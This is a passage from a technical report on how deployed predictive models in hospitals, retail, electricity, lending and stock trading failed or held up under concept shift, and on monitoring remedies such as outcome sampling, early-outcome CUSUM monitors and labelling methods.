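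Andonov and colleagues also tried retraining with the first wave's data. The retrained model scored 0.907 in the summer, against 0.931 for the old one. A neural network fared much worse, at 0.747 against 0.907. The researchers advise against retraining too early, in case the change is temporary. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up 2% of the new training data. The researchers had also tuned the retrained models from scratch, which could explain much of the difference.

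### Models that seemed to hold up

The pandemic had little or no lasting effect on the performance of other hospital models. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* describes a model at a cancer centre whose AUROC fell in late spring 2020 and rose again that summer. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood-culture results from October 2021 to September 2022, after the most disruptive months of the pandemic. The model showed no drift, although 328 of its patients had COVID-19 and its training data included no patients with the disease.

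*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of this kind. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals. They found no significant change in AUROC between years and no surge of alerts during the pandemic. Several of them work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company.

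Their figures are yearly, so a bad April could easily go unnoticed. If alerts doubled for six weeks and were normal for the other 46, the year's total would rise by only about 12%.

AUROC also doesn't measure the share of alerts that are right, which matters to the staff who receive them. It measures whether patients who fall ill get higher scores than those who don't, so it stays the same if every patient's score doubles. At the community hospital in the study, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while about 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Even if the model caught every case, at most 14% of alerts could have been right in 2018 and 10% in 2021, yet AUROC was 0.96 in both years.

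The rise in alerts had begun before COVID-19. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that patients' records had grown longer and so contained more information that could trigger an alert. An analyst who compared only 2019 with 2021 might well have blamed the pandemic.

### Risk scores from before the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs algorithm to rank more than five million veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with outcomes measured the following March. The last column in the table covers the 10% of veterans with the highest scores.

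| Date of the scores | Average predicted risk | Veterans who went into hospital or died | Same, among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The scores from December 2019 looked normal, with the same average and median as a year earlier, but they overstated the risk by about a quarter. No monitor could have found the problem in those records, because whatever reduced the outcomes hadn't happened yet. The number of high-risk veterans couldn't have looked unusual either, because the system ranks people and always counts the top tenth as high-risk.

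The ranking held up. The top tenth contained 47% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome in the first row and 50% in the second. But the share of veterans with a given score who went on to have a hospital stay or die had changed. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes one way this can happen, when a change in hospital procedures leads to different outcomes for patients who arrive in a similar condition.

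The pandemic probably doesn't fully explain the fall, even though people avoided hospitals in March 2020. A fall of a fifth over 90 days is equivalent to about 18 days without a single admission or death among five million people. The pandemic disrupted only the last few weeks of that period and didn't stop admissions altogether. Something else, such as a change in how the agency recorded admissions, may have contributed. The case is still a good example of a concept shift that didn't show in the inputs, but it is less clear that COVID-19 caused the shift.

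By December 2020, nineteen of the inputs had also changed substantially since 2016, including office visits, telephone consultations and blood tests. Most of that change came in the last year, and an input monitor would probably have raised an alarm. Yet the outcome rate in the top tenth fell by only 1.4 points that year, compared with 2.7 points the year before, when the inputs had looked normal. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had changed, performance declined just as much.

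Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018 to measure the drift before the pandemic and 2019 with 2020 to measure the drift during it. The largest fall came between 2018 and 2019, so it appears only in their comparison of the whole period and is easy to miss.

The meaning of a model's inputs can also change later in a crisis. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict the risk of death using data from COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine. It would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people had been vaccinated. *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* may contain a real case. A model of this bacterial disease did worst in 2021 and recovered in 2022. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that unmeasured changes in travel, behaviour and visits to the doctor were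 responsible.

### Empty shelves and quiet offices

The best-known failure in retail was at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company that uses a model to predict whether a product will be on the shelf when its shopper arrives. Fortune reported in 2020 that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% when panic buying began.

The meaning of the inputs clearly changed. A shop that had always had toilet paper on a Tuesday morning no longer did. The inputs probably changed too, since customers were ordering more items and different ones, but Fortune didn't report whether any input monitor raised an alarm. Instacart hardly needed one, because its shoppers find out within hours whether a product is there, and the company could quickly compare predictions with outcomes.

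Electricity is the clearest example of how much depends on the choice of inputs. Many demand forecasts use the weather and the calendar, since people use more electricity on cold days and working days. A lockdown closes offices and factories, so demand on a mild Tuesday changes even though the temperature and the day of the week do not. For a model with only those inputs, the lockdown was very nearly a pure concept shift.

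In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2021), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude found that standard forecasting models performed poorly from the start of the lockdown and that models which kept adjusting to recent demand made much smaller errors. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down earlier, to anticipate the change in French demand.

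To see why recent demand helps so much, suppose a lockdown cuts demand on a mild weekday from its usual 60 gigawatts to 51.

- A model with only weather and calendar inputs forecasts 60 every day and is 9 gigawatts too high every day. Its inputs are ordinary, so an input monitor stays silent.
- A model that averages the normal figure with yesterday's demand is also 9 too high on the first day. From the second day it forecasts 55.5 and is 4.5 too high. An input monitor can detect the change on the second day, because yesterday's demand is now one of the inputs.
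- An adaptive model corrects its forecast each day by half of the previous day's error. Its errors are 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.1 gigawatts on the first four days, and they keep shrinking.

Obst and colleagues' models are more refined. One of their tools, the Kalman filter, sets the size of each correction by comparing how noisy the data are with how fast the underlying pattern seems to be changing. But these models also need yesterday's outcome to be available today. By the definitions used here, an alarm based on yesterday's demand is an outcome monitor, though it may look like an input monitor. A 90-day health forecast can't be corrected this way, because its most recent complete outcomes are three months old.

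### The pandemic in the four-case table

The table applies the four cases from the first section to these systems. Several entries are judgements, because the studies didn't measure everything the table covers.

| System | Did the inputs change? | Did their meaning change? | Input monitor | Predictions | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 24 US hospitals | Yes | Probably, for bacterial sepsis | Could have raised an alarm | Accuracy not measured | Concept shift with changed inputs |
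| Chest X-rays, Mississauga | Yes | Little sign of it | Raised an alarm, late | Steady on average | Covariate shift, with some label shift |
| Deaths on Toronto wards | Yes, in April 2020 | Unknown | Raised an alarm with 14-day windows | Improved with updating | Covariate shift, perhaps more |
| Surgical deaths, Munich | Yes | Weak signs | Would have raised an alarm | Worse, then recovered | Mostly covariate shift |
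| Six models, two German hospitals | Slowly, from before 2020 | Some drift in calibration | No surge in alerts | AUROC steady | No clear pandemic shift |
| Veterans' scores, December 2019 | No | Yes, cause uncertain | Silent | Risk overstated by a quarter | Close to pure concept shift |
| Veterans' scores, December 2020 | Yes | Yes | Would probably have raised an alarm | Slightly worse again | Concept shift with changed inputs |
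| Instacart's stock predictions | Probably | Yes | Not reported | Accuracy fell from 93% to 61% | Concept shift, probably with changed inputs |
| Electricity, weather and calendar only | No | Yes | Silent | Much worse | Close to pure concept shift |
| Electricity, with recent demand | Yes | Yes | Can raise an alarm within a day or so | Recover as the model adapts | Concept shift with changed inputs |

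In most of these systems the pandemic did change the inputs, which supports the objection that pure concept shift is rare in a real crisis. But input alarms were a poor guide to whether a model's performance had suffered. The clearest recorded alarm was on the chest X-rays, where accuracy held steady, while the veterans' scores and the simplest electricity forecasts went wrong with ordinary inputs. Hospital staff in April 2020 could also tell without a statistical test that their patients had changed. They needed to know whether to keep trusting the model, and nurses' complaints and outcome data were more useful for deciding that.

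### Failures that nobody recorded

The rows of this table can't tell us what share of failures in a crisis show up in the inputs, because a failure gets into the literature only if someone notices it, and people are more likely to notice the visible ones. Michigan's nurses complained because the alerts kept coming. If the model had stopped sending alerts and missed patients with sepsis, each nurse would have seen only what looked like an ordinary patient without an alert.

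Uneven documentation can greatly skew the published record. Suppose a crisis damages 100 models, half with a visible change in their inputs and half without. If researchers document 40 of the visible failures and 5 of the silent ones, 89% of the published failures are visible. A reader would conclude that input monitors catch nearly all failures, when they could have caught only half.

The veterans' scores are in the table only because the agency keeps long-term records on millions of people and a research team later analyzed them. The team's study appeared more than five years after the scores went wrong. Few shops, lenders or employers keep comparable records, and fewer let outsiders study them.

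The record is also biased in the other direction. A dramatic collapse such as Instacart's is more likely to be reported than a model that kept working, so the record probably exaggerates how often models failed. It may therefore be an unreliable guide both to how many models failed and to what share of the failures were visible. A fair count would start from a list of models drawn up before the crisis and check the outcomes of every one, whether or not anybody had complained.

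## Checking against financial crises in loans and stock rankings

Lenders keep better records than most users of predictive models. They store the same few facts about every borrower and eventually learn who repaid, so researchers can rebuild a default model years later and test it on every loan in a sample. This avoids some of the bias that comes from studying failures because somebody noticed them.

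### Subprime mortgages before 2008

In 1997 American lenders kept about 70% of the mortgages they made to risky ("subprime") borrowers, and lost money when those borrowers defaulted. By 2006 they were reselling about 85% of such loans to investors (securitization). *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that this shift changed what a credit score meant.

Some facts about a borrower are easy to record and pass on, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Others, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser has inflated the house's value, take an interview or a careful look at the file. An investor can't verify this second, "soft" kind of information, and so won't pay more for a loan because the lender collected it. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has little reason to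 spend money collecting it.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other twenty, whose jobs are at risk, have a 40% chance. A lender that interviews everyone turns the twenty away, and 5% of its loans default. A lender that skips the interviews accepts all 100, and 12% default. The recorded inputs look the same in both cases because they don't include the lender's own behaviour. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, meaning that a relationship estimated under one set of incentives can break when the incentives change. The journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a more active form of the problem, in which lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts even if unreported ones were bad.

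Interest rates support this account. If lenders had stopped using soft information, the rates they charged should have depended more on the recorded facts. The credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006.

To measure the effect on predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 loans from 1997–2000. It predicted whether a borrower would default within 24 months from their credit score, the relative loan size, the interest rate, the loan type and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then applied it to loans from later years. The predicted rates in the table are calculated from their actual rates and average errors.

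| Year of loan | Average credit score | Loans with low documentation | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 26% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 33% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 637 | 39% | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 41% | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 639 | 43% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 44% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

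As a control, they trained a model on low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before resale became so common. The model's average error was about zero.

The inputs also changed, so this was not pure concept shift. By rough calculation, the population stability index was above 0.2 for the relative size of the loan in 2003, credit scores in 2004 and documentation in 2005. The first two calculations assume bell-shaped distributions. An operator would probably have had an alarm to investigate by 2003 or 2004.

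But the investigation might well have been reassuring. Loans had grown relative to house values and more borrowers lacked documentation, but credit scores had risen. The general fall in interest rates after 2000 probably also made the loans look safer, because the model linked low rates to safe borrowers. Overall, the model's average predicted default rate for new loans halved between 2001 and 2004, while its error almost doubled.

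The outcomes came too late to stop much of the lending. The last of the 2004 loans completed their 24 months at the end of 2006, and by then the sample included another 1.4 million loans from 2005 and 2006. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised the defaults its model predicted for no-documentation loans by about 60%.

### Lost information or falling house prices?

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. A borrower who can't make the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than the debt. Palmer (2015), in *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, found that loans from 2006–2007 were about three times as likely to default within three years as loans from 2003–2004, in large part because of falling prices.

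Rajan and colleagues accept that prices explain part of the later errors, but note that the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Prices therefore rose in the two years after loans made in 2004 or before, yet the model missed more than half of the defaults on the 2004 loans. The errors were also larger where soft information should matter most. When they re-estimated the model each year on all earlier loans, its error for 2006 was 20.1 points for borrowers with low documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. The two groups were concentrated in similar postal areas, so local prices can't easily explain the gap, unless borrowers with low documentation were more sensitive to a downturn.

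In their most demanding test, they gave the model the change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known.

| Version of the model | Error for 2005 loans (points) | Error for 2006 loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Trained on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Trained on all earlier years and given future house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

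They conclude that about half of the error remains after accounting for future house prices. The remaining share of the re-estimated model's error is 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. House prices may explain some of this remaining error too. The model had learned their effect mainly from years in which they rose, which is a poor basis for predicting how people behave when prices fall, and state averages hide worse falls in particular towns. However, training on more recent loans had already taught the model some of the effect of lost soft information, so the last row may also understate that effect.

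Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, cast more doubt on resale as the general cause. They studied millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit. Both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were trained on. They call the resale explanation "unsatisfying" because this happened even with loans made after 2008, when this kind of private resale had almost disappeared. They suggest instead that the facts a lender records at the start are not reliably related to the later events that cause people to default. Training on a mix of good and bad years made the logistic regression more stable but hardly helped the machine-learning model they tested, a random forest.

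The researchers disagree about which hidden variable changed, but an input monitor would not detect either change. A model that scores a loan on the day it is made has no input for house prices two years later. If prices then fall and more borrowers with the same recorded facts default, that is concept shift too. The disagreement still affects the remedy, because a lender can go back to interviewing applicants but can't look up future house prices.

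### Missing defaults in 2020

After 2008, mortgage delinquency (the share of borrowers behind on their payments) rose almost in step with unemployment. In the Federal Reserve's data on mortgages and car loans, delinquency rose from 3.5% in early 2006 to 9.4% in the third quarter of 2009, while unemployment rose from 4.7% to 9.6%. Anyone using data from those years to build a model of loan defaults would have had good reason to include unemployment as an input.

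In the second quarter of 2020, unemployment reached almost 15%. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many mortgage defaults to expect, given local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles. The predicted rate peaked at 6.8%, but the actual rate averaged below 2%, and delinquency fell from 3% to 1.8%. This meant between 1.5 and 2.5 million fewer defaults than predicted. Becnel (2021), writing for a US bank regulator, reported that credit card delinquencies also fell in 2020.

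One reason is that losing a job no longer meant losing most of one's income. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021), in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, report that most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work, whereas benefits replace about 40% of earnings in a typical recession. Lenders also let borrowers pause their repayments, an arrangement called forbearance. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million Americans entered forbearance on loans worth $2.3 trillion.

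Forbearance also changed what the records meant. Under the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, a lender could not report a borrower as delinquent if the borrower had been up to date when forbearance began. Lenders also reported some already delinquent loans as current once those loans entered forbearance. Someone who had stopped paying could therefore look the same in the data as someone who paid every month.

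This is a problem for an outcome monitor, because it would have compared the model's predictions with default counts that left out borrowers who had stopped paying under forbearance. When Dettling and Lambie-Hanson counted borrowers who were either delinquent or in forbearance, the share again followed unemployment closely. But Cherry and colleagues found that more than a fifth of borrowers in forbearance kept making full payments, so the number of people who couldn't pay was somewhere between the two measures.

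Cherry and colleagues also used a loan size limit in the relief law to study the effect of forbearance. The law gave borrowers with certain government-backed mortgages a right to forbearance only if their loan was below the limit. Forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common just below the limit than just above it, and the rate of missing defaults was 0.7 points higher, or roughly one missing default for every two additional loans in forbearance. This is good evidence that forbearance reduced recorded defaults, but some of the reduction follows automatically from the reporting rule.

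An input monitor tracking unemployment would have raised an alarm in spring 2020, because the figure was far outside the range in the training data. It would have raised the same alarm if Congress had passed no relief and defaults had soared. As with Meta's change of rules, the hidden variable, here the relief, was public knowledge, so a loan officer who read the news knew about it before any outcomes arrived.

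Retraining on the unusual outcomes of 2020 was also risky, because it would have produced a model that gave unemployment little weight, which would be dangerous in a recession without relief payments. The outcomes were also incomplete. In May 2021, more than a year after the pauses began, over 40% of the people who had entered forbearance were still in it, owing about $60 billion in missed payments. Scoring companies calculate credit scores from the same payment records, so some borrowers could miss a year of payments without their scores changing.

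### Stock rankings in calm and turbulent markets

Traders learn their outcomes in days or weeks, so they can detect a broken model much sooner than mortgage lenders. Many also watch volatility, or how much prices move, and reduce their positions when it rises. The usual measure is the VIX, an index of how much movement option prices imply for the US stock market over the next month.

Sanderink, who proved a limit on what any input monitor can detect, tested this practice on a model that ranks US stocks linked to artificial intelligence by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The simulated trading ran from February 2016 to February 2025 with at most 100 stocks. The measure of skill was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect, 0 is useless and a negative number means the ranking was partly backwards. The correlation averaged 0.064, which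 is small but was enough to make money in the simulation.

The table shows this skill for eight periods. The volatility alarm fired if the VIX was, on most days, above the 67th percentile of its readings over the past year.

| Period | Ranking skill | Average VIX percentile, as published | Volatility alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.088 | 64 | No |
| 2019 | +0.122 | 83 | Yes |
| June–December 2020 | +0.062 | 52 | No |
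| January–September 2021 | −0.040 | 96 | Yes |
| January–June 2022 | −0.024 | 72 | Yes |
| January–June 2023 | +0.104 | 97 | Yes |
| July–December 2023 | +0.034 | 94 | Yes |
| March–July 2024 | −0.013 | 95 | Yes |

On these figures, the alarm fired in all three periods when the model was failing and in three of the five when it was working. Sanderink describes the latter three as profitable periods of high volatility in which the alarm would have stopped trading unnecessarily.

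The percentiles are hard to accept, however. The VIX averaged about 17 in 2023, down from about 26 in 2022, so a typical reading in early 2023 can't have been higher than 97% of those from the year before. The 2021 figure has the same problem, because the VIX averaged about 20 that year, down from 29 in 2020. That figure also contradicts the study's introduction, which says that the model's skill collapsed in 2021 with no sign of it in volatility.

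The actual VIX levels fit the introduction better. A correctly calculated alarm would probably have stayed off in 2021, when small investors were rushing into "meme stocks" and the model was ranking stocks partly backwards. It would probably have stayed off in 2023 too, so the false alarms in that year are weak evidence against volatility alarms. The second half of 2020 is a better example of a model that worked in a turbulent market. The VIX averaged around 26, above its long-run level of about 20, and the model ranked stocks about as well as usual. Over the whole simulation, the correlation between the VIX and the model's skill was only −0.115, so the VIX was a poor guide to whether the model was working.

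The model's own uncertainty was not a much better guide. Sanderink trained a second model to predict how wrong each stock's rank would be, and it had modest success with individual stocks. But when Sanderink averaged these predictions over all the stocks on a given day, they separated bad days (negative skill) from good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55 over 1,865 days. Over 84 days in early 2024, the AUROC was 0.75, which Sanderink attributes to a change in the inputs during that period.

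The low figure fits the theorem, but it could reflect luck as well as concept shift. With 84 unrelated stocks, the average number in the simulation, luck alone moves a day's correlation by about 0.11 in either direction. A model with a constant skill of 0.064 would then have a bad day 28% of the time, and the actual share was about 34%. Many of the bad days may have been due to luck, which no monitor could have predicted.

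An index based mainly on the model's recent results was better than the VIX percentile at identifying periods of good ranking, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.45. Much of that score comes from persistence, because each result covers 20 days of returns and overlaps heavily with the next. The index scored only 0.52 at picking out individual bad days.

Acting on the index also hurt performance. A rule that stopped trading whenever the index was low kept the trader out of the market on 47% of days. It cut the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 2.73 to 1.93 and did not reduce the largest loss in the spring and summer of 2024, which stayed at 7.4%. The model sometimes made money while its ranking was poor, partly because the skill measure covers every stock, while the trader bought only the top ten and bet against the bottom ten.

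These returns probably overstate how well the model works. Sanderink chose the stocks knowing which companies later mattered in artificial intelligence, and the model's median skill on the final 14 months of data was 0.017, below the study's minimum of 0.04.

The study also describes a few weeks of monitoring in spring 2026, outside the simulation. On 13 March the population stability index was 1.93 for the stocks' volatility and 1.85 for their trading volume, far above the usual alarm level. On 2 April a broad tariff announcement hit the market, and the model's skill for the following week was −0.60. The input alarm came almost three weeks before the announcement, but it can't have predicted the tariffs, and the model's average skill in the first quarter was already about −0.145. The index based on results was still just above its warning level on 6 April and had fallen below it by 13 April,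 once the average included the bad week.

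## Adding signals that inputs lack

When input monitors can't detect a change in meaning, an operator needs other information. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor deployed models, found plenty of attention to changes in the inputs but only two sources that monitored the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The operator has four main remedies and would probably try them in this order: add the missing variable to the inputs, check a sample of true outcomes, use early signs of the outcomes, and install an alarm that distinguishes between kinds of change.

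### Giving the model the missing variable

If a hidden variable causes the concept shift, the obvious remedy is to add it to the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues tried this on the income model they moved from California to Puerto Rico. Many of the people most affected worked in jobs that depend on communication, which suggested that language was the missing factor. The census bureau had recorded how well each person spoke English, but the standard dataset left this out. Adding it raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and reduced the accuracy gap with California from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

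The same variable did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, where the model had lost 9.9 points, so a variable that helps with one shift may not help with another. Liu and colleagues also needed several thousand cases with known outcomes from Puerto Rico to work out what was missing. An operator in the first week of a crisis would not have that many known outcomes and would have to guess.

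English proficiency helped because Californians differ in how well they speak English. The model could therefore learn from Californian data how proficiency relates to income, and apply this in Puerto Rico. A variable such as "pandemic" is different, because it had the same value in every past case. Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score as

score = a + b × income + c × pandemic

and "pandemic" is 0 in every row of the training data. The last term is then always zero, so every value of c fits the data equally well. Most training methods would leave c at zero, and a decision tree would never use the variable, because it can't split the cases by something that doesn't vary. When "pandemic" becomes 1, the score stays the same. If c happened to have some other value, the score would change by an amount that no data had ever tested.

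The new variable would still set off an input monitor, because the value 1 has never occurred before, but the operator would learn from the alarm only that there is a pandemic. Some variables are even less informative. The date, for example, is new every day and would make any two periods look different.

A variable is more useful if it already varies in normal times and the crisis will act through it. In the payment system, the firm could check whether the name on the new bank account matches the supplier's name. Suppose the names don't match in 90% of fraudulent requests and 5% of genuine ones.

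| Week | Requests with a mismatch | Share of these that are fraudulent | Share of the rest that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 34 of 500 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Fraud wave | 110 of 500 | 82% | 2.6% |

The fraud wave is now visible in the inputs, because the number of mismatches triples. If the firm holds every mismatched request for a phone call, it stops 90% of frauds in both periods and delays only 20 to 25 genuine suppliers a week. But the concept shift remains. A model trained in ordinary weeks would give a mismatched request a 27% chance of being fraudulent when the true chance was 82%.

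The remedy fails if the new variable's meaning also changes. Fraudsters could open accounts in names that match, and the 90% figure would no longer hold. Unemployment similarly lost its usual link with defaults during the relief programmes of 2020.

### Checking a random sample of outcomes

The second remedy is to find out the true answer for a few cases and count the model's errors. It works for any kind of concept shift, including kinds nobody has thought of.

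Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that operators should treat monitoring as a formal hypothesis test, deciding in advance how large a decline matters and how often the alarm may be wrong. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

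The number of checks follows from those decisions. Suppose a model is normally wrong in a share p₀ of cases, and the operator wants to detect a rise to p₁. If the alarm may go off by mistake in 1% of tests and should catch a real rise 90% of the time, the number of checks is roughly

n = [(2.33 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 2.33 comes from the 1% and the 1.28 from the 90%. For a rise in errors from 5% to 10%, n is about 320. The size of the system doesn't appear in the formula, so a bank with a million customers needs no more checks than one with ten thousand.

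The formula is inaccurate for rare events, so the payment system calls for exact binomial probabilities. Fraud makes up 0.1% of all the firm's email in an ordinary week (10 of 10,000) and 1% during the wave. If the firm draws its checks from all email, it needs 667 of them, and should raise an alarm if it finds four or more frauds. If it draws them only from requests for new bank details, where the rate rises from 2% to 20%, it needs 32, again with an alarm at four frauds. (The formula would have given 499 and 22, which are too few.)

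The first sample is about 20 times as large because only one email in 20 is a request for new bank details. A random 667 emails would contain about 33 such requests, and checking the other 634 would add almost nothing. Thirty-two telephone calls a week is a modest amount of work. With this rule, the firm would have a 91% chance of detecting the wave in its first week and would raise a false alarm about once every five years.

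The smaller sample is so efficient because the firm knew where to look. If fraudsters switched to sending fake invoices, none of the 32 calls would find them, so it is sensible to check a few of the other emails too. Smaller changes also take many more checks to detect. Finding a rise from 2% to 4% would take over 800, which is more than the number of requests the firm receives in a week.

An overall average can hide a serious local problem, as Dolin and colleagues warn. Suppose the wave hits only suppliers in one country, who send a tenth of the requests. A fifth of their requests are now fraudulent, but the overall rate rises only from 2% to 3.8%, and 32 random calls would set off the alarm in about 3% of weeks. Making 32 calls for each of ten countries would solve this, but the firm would then be checking 320 of its 500 requests. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized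 Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses this kind of problem with a method that adjusts which cases to check as it runs.

The checks also have to keep working during the crisis. If suppliers' offices are half empty, many calls will go unanswered, and the firm shouldn't count those requests as genuine. The real supplier isn't expecting a call about a fraudulent request, so there may be more frauds among the unanswered calls than among the answered ones.

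### Making a few labels go further

Experts can be much more expensive than telephone calls, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer experts. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a method developed partly at the telecoms company Ericsson. It uses a second model, the inspector, as a stand-in for the true answers.

1. Sort the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs, about ten in all.
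2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster.
3. Keep the 15 newest labels and spread them to the unlabelled cases nearby, on the assumption that similar cases have the same answer.
4. Retrain the inspector on the result.
5. Raise an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model start to disagree more often.

This gets around the proof that disagreement between models can't reveal pure concept shift, because the inspector has learned from recent outcomes.

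On three datasets with known concept shifts, CDSeer needed labels for 0.6% of cases. In Ericsson's data on network congestion, where equipment upgrades had changed what the measurements meant, it found both shifts in all five runs, and about two in seven of its alarms were false. ECHO, an earlier method, needed labels for 48% of the same cases, and six of its seven alarms were false. On two synthetic datasets, CDSeer found 80% of the shifts, and 48% of its alarms were correct on one dataset and 62% on the other. Pham and colleagues report better figures in their text, but these match settings tuned to each dataset, and an operator couldn't tune the method that way for an unknown crisis.

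CDSeer suits a change of rule, such as Meta's, where the same decision applies to all similar cases. It suits the fraud wave badly, because fraudulent requests that read like genuine ones end up in the same cluster, and the expert labels only one case from it. The method then applies that label to the whole cluster, so there is an 80% chance that it treats every request in the cluster as genuine and a 20% chance that it treats every one as fraudulent. Thirty-two independent calls would give a much better estimate of the fraud rate.

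Experts can also swap the chosen case for an easier one from the same cluster. This saves them time, but if the crisis has mainly affected the difficult cases, the labels won't reflect the change.

### Using early signs of the outcome

Some outcomes have early signs. For example, a borrower who defaults after a year may miss a first payment after a month. Sanderink built a monitor that uses such signs for the stock-ranking model, which predicts returns over 20 trading days.

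After five days, the monitor calculates how well the model's ranking matches the returns so far, instead of waiting the full 20 days. It averages these results over time, giving more weight to recent ones. Each day it adds the average's shortfall from its normal level to a running total. Good days reduce the total, though never below zero, and the alarm goes off when the total gets too large. Keeping a running total in this way is a standard method called CUSUM, which is good at detecting small, persistent declines.

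The early monitor had an AUROC of 0.796 for identifying periods when the model had broken down, compared with 0.714 for a slower monitor that used the full 20-day results. When both detected the same breakdown, the early monitor detected it a median of 25 trading days sooner. In Sanderink's test on 21 breakdowns that had no visible warning in the inputs, the early monitor detected 10 and the slower one detected 5.

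The 25-day lead is based on at most five events, and the early monitor missed more than half of them. The five-day results arrive only 15 trading days before the full ones, so the early data can't explain the whole lead. The rest probably arises because the slower monitor averages over a longer period and therefore responds later to poor results.

Sanderink also compared the early monitor with one based on inputs. On breakdowns without visible warning, the early monitor scored 0.760 and the input-based one scored 0.393. Sanderink acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because breakdowns were put in that category when an input monitor stayed quiet. The comparison with the slower monitor doesn't have this problem.

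An early sign is useful only while it keeps its usual relation to the final outcome, and a crisis can change that relation too. In the payment system, a real supplier whose money has gone to a fraudster will eventually complain. Suppose half of these suppliers complain within ten days. An ordinary week's frauds would then lead to 5 quick complaints, and a week of the fraud wave to 50. But if the suppliers' staff are at home and only a tenth complain that quickly, the wave would produce 10. About 3% of ordinary weeks would produce 10 or more by chance. Forbearance had a similar effect on mortgage records in 2020.

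Some measures look like early outcomes but contain no information about outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a popular open-source method that estimates a model's accuracy by assuming the model's own probabilities are correct. For the payment system, this method would multiply 500 requests by 2% and report 10 expected frauds every week, including the weeks that actually had 100. According to the paper, such estimates become biased when the concept changes and usually make the model look better than it is.

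### Alarms that identify the kind of change

A rise in errors shows that something is wrong, but not whether to retrain the model. The operator needs a new model if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, but retraining may waste labels if only the mix of inputs has changed. Two recent systems are designed to distinguish these cases.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets. When an outcome arrives, WATCH calculates the prediction's error and the share of past errors that were at least as large. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the shares will not be evenly spread.

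To bet that errors have become larger, the gambler can multiply the money by 1.5 − p after each case, where p is the share. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler should expect no profit. By a standard theorem, the chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%. But if every new error is among the largest tenth of past errors, the average multiplier is about 1.45, and the gambler reaches $100 after about 13 cases. WATCH works on the same principle but spreads its money over several bets, so it would take somewhat longer.

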